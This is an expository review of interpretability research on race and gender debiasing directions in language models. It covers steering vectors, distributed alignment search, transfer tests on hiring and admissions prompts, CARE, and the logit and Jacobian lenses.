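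Distributed alignment search found successful edits on the gender task that, in 81% to 100% of cases, got most of their effect through the planted pathways, for the three kinds of pathway that push individual neurons beyond their normal range. On a grammar task, the share ranged from 0.2% to 76%, depending on the model and the pathway. A high success rate for a trained direction is therefore poor evidence about the model's own mechanism.

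The results were more reassuring in unmodified models. Liu and Chen reran each successful edit while forcing later neurons to stay within the range seen in ordinary runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. At most 0.2% of the successful edits that added a difference-of-means vector depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. The clearest exceptions came from Qwen2.5-7B, when they barred the search from using the direction it had first found and the main directions of variation. About 30% of the successes on the grammar task then looked suspicious, though there were only about 155 of them.

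The clamping test is much better at detecting single neurons pushed out of range than abnormal combinations of neurons. On planted pathways that push single neurons out of range, the same measure flagged 80% to 94% of the false successes. When every neuron stayed within its own range and only the combination was abnormal, it flagged at most 2.6%. These results support Makelov and colleagues' claim about trained directions. For directions estimated by averaging, they suggest that the single-neuron form of the illusion is rare, but they don't show whether the combination form is.

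### A difference of means can do it too

Debiasing directions usually come from the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues recommend working there because everything earlier layers write at a token position has to pass through it. That information therefore can't bypass the edit, but later layers may still respond to the edited activation in ways they never respond to a natural one.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with a difference of means. Four inputs, two from class A and two from class B, feed three units that output zero unless their input is positive. The score is the sum of the units' outputs, and a positive score means "A". The last two rows of the table show the B inputs after the edit.

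| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, plus vector | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, plus vector | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding the vector turns both B inputs into "A". For the second input, it does so through unit 1, which a real A input also uses. For the first, it works only through unit 3, which is inactive on all four natural inputs. The same vector can therefore work through the model's own mechanism on one input and through a mechanism that natural inputs don't use on another. Grant and colleagues extend the example so that unit 3 also feeds a third answer, C. The edit still gives "A" in some contexts, but in others it gives "C" where no natural input would. A debiasing vector with this flaw could look harmless on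 test résumés and cause unintended decisions on a different form of application.

They also compared real activations before and after three common kinds of intervention, including a difference of means, and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution. This shift is often harmless because it doesn't affect later layers. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) proposes to reduce the risk of harm by choosing subspaces whose contents are nearly independent, so that swapping the contents of one rarely produces a combination the model has never processed. Such independence is hard to achieve for a race direction estimated from names that also suggest class and age.

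### A successful edit doesn't show where something is stored

Papers on debiasing often report the layer where the vector works best, but this doesn't establish that the model stores the bias there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) notes that such experiments don't show whether editing somewhere else would have worked as well. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, ran that comparison for truthfulness.

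One experiment used probes to choose the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adding difference-of-means vectors at those heads made the model's answers more truthful while keeping them informative. The same kind of edit did much worse at 16 randomly chosen heads, tested over 16 random draws (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸). By the usual standards, this is a strong result with a good control.

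Wang and Veitch then trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, using an objective designed for aligning whole models. The trained edits at the chosen heads did about as well as fine-tuning the output weights of all the heads, but so did trained edits at random heads. The chosen heads kept only a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. Wang and Veitch also tried editing 24 random heads one at a time. Five were as effective, and none of the five had scored well on the probe.

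The first control was misleading because it compared the heads using an edit that favoured those chosen by probing. The probe and the average difference are computed from the same activations, so where the probe finds little signal, the average difference is mostly noise, even if a better edit there would work. A fair control has to be optimised as much as the candidate. If a researcher searches over layers and strengths for a debiasing vector, the random vectors should get the same search. This result concerns heads rather than directions in the residual stream, and the edits were more flexible than a fixed vector because their strength varied with the input. It still shows that we can't infer where a model stores a concept from where an edit works.

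### One vector, four tasks

Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, questions whether a vector has a single effect. He trained one steering vector by gradient descent so that adding it at four different sizes steered a model towards four different tasks, one of which was writing in a negative tone. Each size steered the model towards only its own task. He also trained two vectors that each steered towards one task but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

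Both results contradict assumptions that usually come with the idea that concepts are directions: that a longer vector means more of the same thing, and that adding two vectors combines their meanings. Later layers could break both assumptions. Suppose one unit switches on when the projection passes 5, and a second, with a stronger and different effect, switches on at 10. The same direction would then have one effect at length 7 and another at length 15. Similarly, a unit that needs input from two vectors to switch on would respond to their sum but not to either vector alone.

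One objection is that Hewitt trained his vectors to do this, whereas a difference of means is computed from the model's own activations. Hewitt sees no reason to call averages more natural. He argues that the mean of many activations in a high-dimensional space is itself an odd object, and that trained vectors steer better while damaging the text less. He invites anyone who relies on the distinction to define it and show that the definition holds up against his counterexamples.

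Whether a trained vector steers better than the difference of means depends on how it is trained. In the AXBENCH comparison, a vector trained on desired text scored far below the difference of means, and one trained jointly for detection and steering scored far above it. More importantly, a vector can steer well without showing where the model represents a concept. Wang and Veitch's trained edits were the most effective in their study but did not help locate truthfulness.

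The case for difference-of-means vectors is reasonable, and Hewitt grants that the intuition behind them has some merit. Researchers don't choose such a vector's direction for its effect on the output, so the method doesn't favor unused pathways the way distributed alignment search did in Liu and Chen's models. The vector also has a natural size, unlike a trained vector, because adding it at strength 1 moves one group's average exactly onto the other's. Hewitt asks for a definition of a natural edit, and a first attempt could be an edit that leaves activations where real inputs put them. Grant's example shows that a difference of means can fail this test on individual inputs, because matching the average doesn't guarantee that each activation lands somewhere normal. Difference-of-means vectors have a partial advantage, which disappears when researchers search over layers, signs and large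 strengths for the version that works best.

Hewitt's constructions prove that a direction can have several unrelated effects, so anyone who claims that a particular race direction has only one effect needs to show it. Hewitt says the constructions don't rule out directions that behave linearly.

### Whether behaviour picks out one vector

Even if a vector has a steady, well-behaved effect, other vectors may have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that such vectors always exist. Adding a small multiple αv of a vector v to an activation changes the model's output scores by roughly αJv, where the matrix J records how strongly each score responds to each coordinate of the activation. If some vector u satisfies Ju = 0, then v plus any multiple of u has the same effect as v, so behaviour alone can't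 distinguish them.

The algebra is correct, but the argument applies only if such a u exists. J changes from prompt to prompt, so u would have to be a null direction of J on every prompt. A model also has far more output scores than activation coordinates, so J may have no exact null directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the size of the null space from how much the activations vary, and in Llama-3.1-8B they find appreciable variation along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But later layers can still use a direction along which activations never vary. In the toy network, h₂ never varies, yet it has the largest weight. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified the link between low variation and the null space.

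Their experiments also provide weaker support than the headline result suggests. When they added random vectors orthogonal to v, classifiers for traits such as politeness and formality barely detected a difference. But the random vectors had length one, while v kept the length produced by averaging, so the disturbance may have been small. When the two had equal length, adding the orthogonal vector changed the next-token scores by 54% to 105% as much as steering with v had. They count this as equivalence because replacing v with a random vector changed the scores even more. For Qwen, adding the orthogonal vector changed the scores 0.67 to 0.73 times as much as replacing v did. The expected ratio would be 1/√2, or 0.71, if v and a random vector had equally large and unrelated effects, so the Qwen figures give no sign that later layers are insensitive to the orthogonal vector.

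Results already described are better evidence that different directions can have similar effects. Braun's seven prompt types produced distinct vectors that steered about equally well. In Llama, Gupta's vectors for different cues pointed in nearly unrelated directions, but each had much of the same effect as the others.

Orthogonal vectors can remove a bias through the same mechanism. For example, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 are orthogonal, but each has a component of 0.71 along (1, 0). If only that component affects the bias, both vectors will work for the same reason. At most 1/c² mutually orthogonal unit vectors can have a component of c along one direction, which allows 11 vectors when c = 0.3. If a search found a hundred orthogonal vectors that all removed a bias at the same modest length, a single shared direction probably couldn't explain them.

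### Checking a debiasing direction

For a race direction estimated as a difference of means, these results suggest three checks that most debiasing papers leave out.

Testing a vector at several strengths can help show whether the model uses its direction. If it does, strength 1 should shift the model's log-odds of "Yes" for one group about as far as changing the names does, and strengths between 0 and 1 should shift them by intermediate amounts. A vector that does nothing until strength 5 probably works through a different mechanism. Xu's strongest judge vectors moved scores about twice as far as the real cue, so we learn less about the cue from those settings than we would from weaker ones. Hewitt's result is a reason to read the model's other outputs at each strength too, because a vector could change race-related decisions at one strength and the tone of rejection letters at another.

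The midpoint edit that Karvonen and Marks used keeps the projection in its usual range, but a normal-looking activation at the edited layer doesn't show that the model ordinarily uses the direction. On Liu and Chen's gender task, two standard measures of distance from natural activations did worse than chance at identifying false successes (AUROC 0.21 to 0.46), meaning that those edits tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. A more informative test is to rerun the résumés with the edit applied, hold later neurons to the ranges seen in unedited runs that gave the same answer, and check whether the racial gap stays closed. If the gap reopens, the edit was relying on activity that doesn't occur in ordinary screening. Even if it stays closed, the edit may still rely on an abnormal combination of individually normal values.

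One test is to train a second vector that closes the same gap but is orthogonal to the first, then compare the two at equal length and under the same range checks. If the second fails or needs to be much longer, that is some evidence that the first is special. If it works equally well, the next step is to remove the component that the two vectors' effects on a later layer share, and test both again. If the effects disappear, this suggests that both vectors act through the same variable. If both vectors still work, the model has more than one way to produce an unbiased answer, and the edit alone doesn't show that either vector is its representation of race.

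## Whether the direction works on new prompts, tasks and data

A direction that represents race should keep working wherever the model takes race into account, while one that represents a shortcut should fail once the shortcut is no longer correlated with race. In the letterhead example, the edit appeared to work perfectly until both groups used the letterhead equally often. Researchers look for such failures by estimating a direction on one kind of input and applying it to another.

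A direction that fails this test may still represent race. The model may encode race differently in the new setting, or the edit may push activations there out of their usual range. The vector may also have little to change there. For example, the effect of the cue vectors in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) depended mainly on where researchers applied them and much less on where they had trained them.

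A direction can also transfer to a new task where the model's decisions are similar across groups. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) used a direction for a user's expertise, taken from one task, to steer hiring decisions, and this noticeably changed hiring rates in every model. Internal signals that influence hiring differed with the race and gender suggested by the candidate's name, but hiring rates did not differ significantly between the groups, so testing only the decisions would have found no bias to remove.

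Success in a new setting is also ambiguous, because the direction may encode a correlate of the intended concept that is present there too. For example, names correlate with social class in university applications as well as in job applications.

### Interchange interventions and distributed alignment search

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) asked two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, whether to admit university applicants and whether to hire job candidates. Each profile contained a first name and three qualifications, such as grade average, number of clubs and number of recommendation letters. They used 100 names for each of four groups (White, Black, Latino and Asian).

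They looked for race with distributed alignment search, training a whole subspace (a set of directions and all their combinations) instead of a single direction. It works as follows:

1. Pick two profiles, a target and a source. In one of their examples, the target is Scott, with a grade average of 3.46, and the source is Deandre, with 1.61.
2. Give the model the target's qualifications with the source's name, and record its answer. This is an interchange intervention on the text, and its result is the answer that the edit should reproduce.
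3. Run the model on the two original profiles and record their activations, h_target and h_source, at one layer and token position.
4. Replace the target's component in the subspace with the source's: h′ = h_target − P h_target + P h_source, where P projects an activation onto the subspace.
5. Let the model continue from h′, compare its answer with the one from step 2, and adjust the subspace by gradient descent to make the two agree more often.

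The score is the share of new pairs on which the answers agree, which would be about 50% by chance. In Gemma, it reached 85% for admissions at layer 10 of 18 and 84% for hiring at layer 12. Both results come from the last token of the prompt. At the last token of the name, the best score was 66%, although differences in name length may have misaligned some activations. LLaMA reached only 72%.

Nguyen and Tan found that smaller subspaces debiased better but needed more training examples. They settled on 500 of 2,048 dimensions for Gemma and 1,000 dimensions for LLaMA. The basic method requires a manual search for the number of dimensions, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces that search with a trained mask.

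It is less clear that the subspace encodes race. The answer in step 2 depends on the whole name, so training favors a subspace that encodes anything about the name that affects the decision, including gender and social class. The subspace could do just as well by encoding a single number for how much the name helps the applicant. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), which introduced the method, reports a similar problem: a subspace that matched the entailment relation between words perfectly consisted of smaller parts that encoded which words were present. A 500-dimensional subspace also has plenty of room for separate facts about individual names.

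### From admissions to hiring, lists and stated race

Nguyen and Tan measured bias by comparing the model's decisions on the same profile of qualifications across the four races. They took the standard deviation of the four decisions, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, averaged it over profiles and multiplied by 100. A profile scores 43.3 if one race gets a different answer from the other three, and 50 if two races get a yes and two get a no. Gemma's score of 13.54 in admissions therefore means the decision varied with race on 27% to 31% of profiles.

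This score also counts differences between groups that cancel out across profiles. LLaMA scored 14.20 in admissions, although its acceptance rates for the four groups were all between 50.5% and 56%. Much of its score must come from responses to individual names that favoured one group on some profiles and another group on others.

Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its bias score in admissions to 19.60, and several other fairness prompts made it reject almost everyone. The researchers then edited the activations, mainly by replacing each applicant's component in the race subspace with the average over applicants. The table gives the bias score after each edit and, in brackets, the change in acceptance rate in percentage points.

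| Test on Gemma | Before | Averaging in the race subspace | Removing a random subspace | Averaging the whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, own subspace | 13.54 | 5.75 (+5.0) | 0 (−55.4) | 11.94 (−0.8) |
| Hiring, own subspace | 8.55 | 5.31 (+2.3) | 0 (−64.4) | 29.30 (−23.8) |
| Hiring, admissions subspace | 7.28 | 2.67 (+4.3) | 3.95 (+5.7) | 20.67 (−38.1) |
| Admissions as a list, free-text subspace | 9.50 | 3.11 (−37.2) | 6.52 (+23.0) | 15.19 (−7.8) |
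| Admissions with race stated, name subspace | 22.32 | 4.83 (+20.5) | 23.03 (−5.3) | 5.05 (+16.2) |

When the edit was transferred to hiring, the range of hiring rates across the four groups narrowed from 61–71% to 69–71%. But removing a random 500-dimensional subspace reduced the bias almost as much, so much of the benefit may come from disturbing a quarter of the activation. The fairest control would be to average within a random subspace, which Nguyen and Tan do not report. Swapping also transferred badly. The admissions subspace reproduced the effect of a new name less well in hiring than hiring's own subspace did, and hiring's subspace was close to chance in admissions. Nguyen and Tan suggest that a swap has to reproduce the representation accurately, while debiasing only has to disturb part of it.

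When the prompt presented the same kind of profile as a bulleted list, the edit reduced the acceptance rate from 41% to 4%. The bias score also fell, but only because a model that rejects nearly everyone can hardly treat people differently. The prompts differed in more than layout. The free-text prompt gave the university's acceptance rate as 1% and asked the model to be very selective, while the list gave it as 20% and asked the model to consider carefully.

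A subspace trained on lists reduced bias in free text from 10.94 to 6.44, with little change in acceptance. If Gemma used unrelated representations for the two formats, neither subspace should have worked on the other format. The evidence that the representations overlap is weak, though, because averaging the whole activation reduced bias nearly as much, to 7.31.

In the last test, the prompt left out the name and stated the applicant's race. Gemma accepted 19% of White applicants and 57% to 71% of applicants from the other groups, although it had favoured White applicants when it saw names. Intervening on the race subspace reduced the bias no more than averaging the whole activation did. Gemma may represent race the same way in both cases but respond to it in opposite ways, so this result doesn't show that it represents stated race differently from race inferred from a name. If the responses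 are opposite, a subspace trained to reproduce the effect of names would be unsuited to correcting the bias from stated race.

Results for LLaMA were worse. In hiring, averaging within its own race subspace raised the bias score from 26.79 to 37.84. Acceptance fell from 83% to 20% for Asian candidates and rose from 50% to 85% for White candidates, reversing the ranking. No transfer worked. One edit reduced the bias score to zero, but it did so by making the model accept every candidate.

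### Affine concept editing

Karvonen and Marks knew of this poor transfer and set up their own study partly to test for it. They estimated directions from 116 short decision scenarios written by a language model, then applied them to real résumés from information technology workers. Their method, affine concept editing, is the midpoint edit described earlier. It has four steps at each layer:

1. Average the activations over all token positions, separately for the two groups. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
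2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each coordinate by its standard deviation σ (plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero), and rescale the result to length one. This gives the direction u, proportional to (r₊ − r₋)/σ.
3. Compute the midpoint, b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
4. Edit both directions at once, replacing each activation v with v − (v·u_race − b_race)u_race − (v·u_gender − b_gender)u_gender.

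Dividing by σ in step 2 gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot for other reasons. This reduced the damage to the Gemma-3 models' exam scores, but the edit no longer closes the whole gap between the group averages. Suppose the averages differ by (3, 1) and the standard deviations are 3 and 1. Dividing gives (1, 1), or (0.71, 0.71) at unit length. The edit then removes (2, 2) from the difference and leaves (1, −1), whereas without the division it would remove the whole difference.

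### Realistic résumés, and colleges instead of names

With short prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, the four open models showed racial gaps of 2% or less. Adding Meta's office locations and a description of its culture raised the gap in Mistral Small from 2% to 11%. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6% to 9% under the same conditions. Asking these models to explain their reasoning removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. None of the explanations that Karvonen and Marks checked mentioned race or gender. The gap remained when they deleted the passages on diversity from Meta's text, so those passages did not cause it.

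The edit brought every gap below 2.5%, with the small losses of exam accuracy described earlier. The change in acceptance rates is more worrying. Rates moved by at most 1.8 points on the simple prompts, but on the realistic ones Gemma-3 12B went from accepting 53.5% of candidates to 67.0%, a rise of 13.5 points. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain the whole rise. Raising one of two equal groups to the level of the other raises the average by half the gap. The largest average gap in the study was a racial gap of 12 points, so closing it and a gender gap of the same size would add at most 12 points. The edit must also have made the model more willing to accept candidates in general.

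In the college test, the researchers removed the names and added a line saying which college's alumni network the candidate belonged to. Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, signalled a Black candidate, while Georgetown and Emory, in the same two cities, signalled a White one. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The edit reduced this gap to low levels, even though its directions came from scenarios unrelated to colleges.

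The result is good evidence against the simplest shortcuts, which gives some support to the researchers' view that the directions capture something more fundamental. A direction that tracked rare first names or their spelling should not affect how a model treats Howard and Georgetown. The result is weaker evidence that the direction represents race itself. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college also suggests prestige, region and academic focus. A direction estimated from names may include social class, which overlaps with these. Morehouse is also a men's college and Emory is not, so the gender direction may have contributed. The race direction may instead track whether a candidate would count towards a company's diversity, which names and colleges can both suggest. The researchers' main comparison is between edited and unedited models, without equally large edits along random directions,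 so it doesn't show how much of the reduction is specific to these directions.

### Why the two studies disagree

Nguyen and Tan conclude that race representations are specific to the setting, while Karvonen and Marks report that their directions generalise robustly, though the two studies differ in almost every respect.

| | Nguyen and Tan | Karvonen and Marks |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 2 and 3 billion parameters | 12 to 27 billion |
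| Bias before the edit | Gemma favoured White and Asian names | Favoured Black and female candidates |
| Estimator | Subspace trained on the model's answers | Difference of means, rescaled |
| Dimensions | 500 or 1,000 | One for race and one for gender |
| Place of the edit | Last token, one layer | Every token, every layer |
| Measure of bias | Variation across four versions of a profile | Gap in interview rates between two groups |
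| Successful transfer | Beats control edits and keeps acceptance steady | Leaves a much smaller gap than no edit |

Part of the disagreement comes from how success was defined. The gap between White and Black acceptance rates fell in all three of Nguyen and Tan's transfer tests on Gemma, from 9.8 points to 0.8 in hiring, from 7.0 to 1.5 on lists (with the sign reversed), and from 38.3 to 7.5 with race stated. By gap size alone, all three would count as improvements. Nguyen and Tan rejected two because acceptance rates moved too far or a control did equally well. By the same standard, the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B would at least need an explanation.

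Where the edit is made probably matters too. Averaging the whole last-token activation at layer 10 removes almost everything that distinguishes one applicant from another at that point, yet Gemma's bias in admissions fell only from 13.54 to 11.94. Later layers presumably recovered information about the names from earlier token positions. How much they recover may depend on the prompt's layout, so an edit at one token could work on free text and fail on a list even if race has the same direction in both. An edit at every token and layer prevents later layers from recovering the information this way.

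The number of dimensions could explain why acceptance collapsed. Removing 500 random dimensions made Gemma reject every applicant in the original admissions test, so a subspace of that size probably contains much besides race. Changing one or two directions disturbs the rest of the activation far less. The training data may also have contributed, because Nguyen and Tan trained each subspace on one template with different details filled in, and the training rewarded whatever produced the right answers in that template. Averaging over 116 different scenarios should cancel more of what is specific to any one of them.

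Larger models may also represent race more consistently, but these results can't show that. LLaMA, the larger of the two small models, did worse than Gemma.

The opposite biases might reflect how developers trained the models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited fourteen models with more than 24,000 pairs of applications each. In OpenAI's models, the racial gap went from 2.1 points in favour of White candidates in 2023 to 0.6 points in favour of Black candidates in 2024, and had disappeared by 2026. A model's age alone doesn't explain the opposite biases, since Gemma 2B also dates from 2024. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026), a study of 29 models, found that alignment training shifts the internal representations of race and gender towards higher hiring odds for Black and female candidates, and shifts the representation of disability towards lower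 odds for disabled candidates.

If a model learned in training to favour candidates it recognises as Black, one direction might capture the bias whether names or colleges indicate race. Gemma 2B's bias may instead come from associations with particular names, in which case a direction would transfer less well. Neither study tests this, and neither varies the estimator, the number of dimensions or the place of the edit while keeping the model fixed. An easy first experiment would be to run affine concept editing on Gemma 2B with Nguyen and Tan's free-text and list prompts, keeping the stated acceptance rate the same. If it worked on both sets of prompts, the problem was the original method rather than how Gemma represents race.

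### One concept encoded in two ways

Suppose the model encodes race differently in the two formats. In free text, Black and White applicants might differ by (1, 1), and in lists by (1, −1). A direction estimated from free text would be (0.71, 0.71). In lists, the two groups would have the same projection onto this direction, since 1 × 0.71 − 1 × 0.71 = 0. The transfer would fail completely, even though both differences include the component (1, 0) and the free-text direction includes nothing merely correlated with race.

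Karlekar and colleagues developed their method, CARE, to find both parts. It requires examples from several contexts, each labelled with its context and with whether the concept is present. From these it learns one shared direction w₀ and, for each context z, a residual direction w_z orthogonal to w₀. Both have length one. The predicted probability that the concept is present is

p = σ(w₀·h + w_z·h + b)

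where h is the activation, b is a constant, and σ here is the function that turns any number into a probability. In the example, w₀ would be (1, 0) and the residuals (0, 1) and (0, −1). The shared direction can also work alone, without knowledge of the context. An optional penalty discourages it from predicting much better in some contexts than in others.

The researchers tested CARE on grammatical number (singular or plural), harmful requests and toxic statements about social groups, using four models with up to 7 billion parameters. For grammatical number, the contexts were simple subjects, such as "The boy", and subjects with a relative clause. In the training data, the context predicted the right label 95% of the time, so a method could do well using the context alone. The test data kept, removed or reversed this correlation. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

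| Concept and model | Method | Same correlation | None | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Detecting the context alone (expected) | 95 | 50 | 5 |
| Number, Ministral 3B | Difference of means | 93.3 | 50.0 | 6.0 |
| Number, Ministral 3B | CARE, shared direction | 99.0 | 89.7 | 79.4 |
| Number, Ministral 3B | CARE, shared plus residual | 93.3 | 50.0 | 6.1 |
| Harmful requests, Gemma 2B | Difference of means | 94.7 | 69.3 | 44.0 |
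| Harmful requests, Gemma 2B | CARE, shared direction | 91.0 | 86.8 | 81.5 |
| Harmful requests, Gemma 2B | CARE, shared plus residual | 96.7 | 70.4 | 43.4 |

For grammatical number, the difference of means behaved almost exactly like a detector of relative clauses. The shared direction was much more robust, but adding the residual in Ministral brought the shortcut back. One of CARE's two versions had the best accuracy in 28 of 30 combinations of task, model, layer and test data, but some of these accuracies were still low. On harmful requests at one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, the shared direction had the best accuracy under the reversed correlation with only 44.5%.

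The steering results were less one-sided, with one of CARE's versions having the strongest effect in 19 of the 30 cases and the difference of means in the other 11. In GPT-2, the difference of means classified grammatical number with only 6% accuracy under the reversed correlation, yet swapping projections along it changed the verb more effectively than CARE did. Classification applies one threshold to all the examples, and a relative clause can shift the projections of singular and plural subjects to the same side of it. The projections may still differ between singular and plural within each construction, so poor classification in a new setting isn't enough to conclude that a direction no longer encodes the concept.

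The test closest to social bias used statements about five groups absent from the training data, including Muslims and Native Americans. The shared direction had the best average accuracy in all three combinations of model and layer. When each group was counted separately, it was the best method in 11 of 15 cases. A direction for prejudice in general should transfer to new groups in this way, although the test concerned toxic language rather than biased decisions.

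It is unclear how much of CARE's advantage comes from its use of contexts. Karlekar and colleagues randomly flipped half of the context labels in the training data for grammatical number, which left the labels with no information. The shared direction's accuracy under the reversed correlation fell only from 77.6% to 75.0% in Ministral, and it rose from 83.5% to 88.0% in GPT-2. The researchers present this as robustness to wrong labels, but it also suggests that something else in the training, such as the fixed length of the directions, produces much of the gain over ordinary classifiers.

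### Telling a correlate from a different encoding

To check whether CARE recovers the right structure, the researchers planted artificial concepts in noise taken from real GPT-2 activations, then swapped the residuals between contexts. If the residuals contain part of the concept, using the wrong one should lower accuracy. The last three columns give percentage accuracy under the reversed correlation, with CARE using the correct residual and one of its penalties.

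| Planted structure | Effect of swapping residuals | Difference of means | Logistic regression | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared direction only, plus a misleading shift between contexts | Almost none | 83.5 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Shared direction plus a part specific to each context | Small | 90.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Specific parts that partly oppose the shared direction | Large | 55.8 | 95.8 | 99.7 |
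| Conflicting directions with nothing useful in common | Large | 30.3 | 54.1 | 96.4 |

An ordinary classifier was enough in the first two cases and nearly enough in the third. CARE had a clear advantage only when the contexts had nothing useful in common.

The swap test could help explain why transfer from free text to lists failed. It would involve training CARE on both formats and exchanging the residuals. A large loss of accuracy would suggest that part of the model's encoding of race differs between the formats, while no loss would suggest that training on free text alone had pulled the direction towards a correlate of race.

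This reasoning has two limits. First, a residual captures whatever predicts the label within its context. If a formal letterhead correlated with race only in the free-text profiles, that residual would include it, and the model would seem to encode race differently there. Second, a correlate present in every context would go into the shared direction. If the names suggest social class in both free text and lists, combining the formats won't separate class from race. Separating them requires contexts in which the correlation between class and race differs in strength, so researchers have to suspect a correlate before they can choose contexts that test for it.

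### When a vector is unreliable even at home

A vector that fails in a new setting may already have been unreliable in the old one. Braun measured this baseline reliability for all 36 behaviours, estimating each vector from 250 pairs of examples and testing it on 500 new questions of the same kind. Steering made the desired answer less likely relative to the other option on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across the behaviours. Without such a baseline, we could conclude little about transfer from a 30% failure rate on lists.

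Two measurements on the training activations predicted which vectors would be reliable. One was how closely the individual pairs agreed in direction. The other was how far apart the two sets of activations were along the vector, relative to the spread within each set.

Comparing the length of the vector with the lengths of the individual differences within pairs is a quick way to check how well those differences agree. If they all have the same length L, the vector, which is their average, has length L × c, where c is the average cosine between it and the individual differences. In Braun's data, the individual differences were about twice as long as the vector for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, which corresponds to a cosine of roughly 0.5. For the hardest behaviours, they were more than four times as long, which puts the cosine below 0.25. In those cases the large differences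 mostly cancel out when averaged, and there may be no single direction to find.

High agreement doesn't mean that a vector encodes a concept. Putting an instruction before the training questions made the differences agree much more closely, but the resulting vectors steered no better. The agreement presumably rose because every pair then differed by similar words. A race vector could show high agreement for the same reason if every pair of résumés contrasted the same two names.

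Vectors from different types of prompt, some with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours, but often not on the same questions. For some pairs of prompt types, the effects on individual questions were negatively correlated. Two race vectors could therefore reduce the average gap equally well while changing the decisions on different people's applications. Comparing the vectors' effects on each résumé, rather than on the average gap, would reveal this.

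## Reading what the direction contains

If a race vector works on names in free text but fails on a bulleted list, the failure alone doesn't show what the vector was tracking. To form a guess, researchers turn the vector into something they can read, such as a list of the texts that activate it, the words it makes more likely or the labelled features it consists of. These readings often disagree because they describe different properties of the vector.

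### Texts with extreme projections

The simplest way to interpret a direction is to project the activations from a large collection of texts onto it, sort the texts by projection, and look for what those at each end have in common. Both ends matter equally when the direction is the average activation for Black candidates minus the average for White candidates.

The result of sorting texts by their projection onto a debiasing direction depends on which texts are in the collection. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) cites earlier research in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. Every activation has some projection onto a debiasing direction, so the extremes of a general collection may also lie far outside the range that résumés cover. Sorting the résumés separately keeps the extremes within that range.

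Even a consistent list doesn't show what the model does with the projection. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features from a learned dictionary that were both active when a prompt asked for the colour of grass. Their top texts were similar, mostly computer code about the colour green, and both directly raised the probability of green-related words. Suppressing one of them changed the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other changed nothing.

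### The logit lens

To choose its next token, a model compares the final residual stream with one stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. The dot product is that token's score, or logit. The logit lens applies the same step to a vector v from an earlier layer:

score of token w = u_w · v

where u_w is the stored vector for w. The output is a ranked list of tokens. The lowest scores are worth reading too, since they are the highest scores for −v.

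*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives a good example of what the logit lens can add. The researchers ran the injected-thought test on Gemma-3 27B with vectors for 500 concepts, such as "bread". They then took the difference between the mean of the vectors the model often detected and the mean of those it seldom detected. The lens gave "facts" and "knowledge" at one end of this direction and "confused" and "ambiguous" at the other, so they suggest that the direction captures something like confidence.

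They also tested how much of the effect this readable direction explained. Detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0% when they gave often-detected vectors the projections of rarely detected ones, and to 44.4% when they kept the projections and swapped everything else. So the words describe only part of what made a vector detectable.

The logit lens is reliable only if the later layers leave the vector's meaning unchanged. That assumption is reasonable near the end of the model but often fails earlier, where the top tokens may be gibberish. The lens also measures only how much a vector promotes particular words, so it could miss a vector that represents a candidate as a woman without making the model more likely to write "woman" next.

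### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a lens that takes the later layers into account. The paper is Anthropic's original account of the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that records how much each coordinate of an output changes when each coordinate of an input changes slightly. For each layer ℓ, they compute

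J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and h_final,t′ is the final residual stream at the same position or a later one. The average is over positions and 1,000 prompts. The score of token w for a direction v is u_w · (J_ℓ v). If J_ℓ left every vector unchanged, this score would be the same as the logit lens score.

Suppose the residual stream has two axes, and the stored vectors are (1, 0) for "Yes" and (0, 1) for "woman". The logit lens gives the vector v = (1, 0) a score of 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "woman". Suppose also that the later layers cancel the value on the first axis and write twice that value on the second. Then J_ℓ v = (0, 2), so the J-lens gives 0 for "Yes" and 2 for "woman", which shows that v is about women, although the logit lens made it look like a push towards "Yes".

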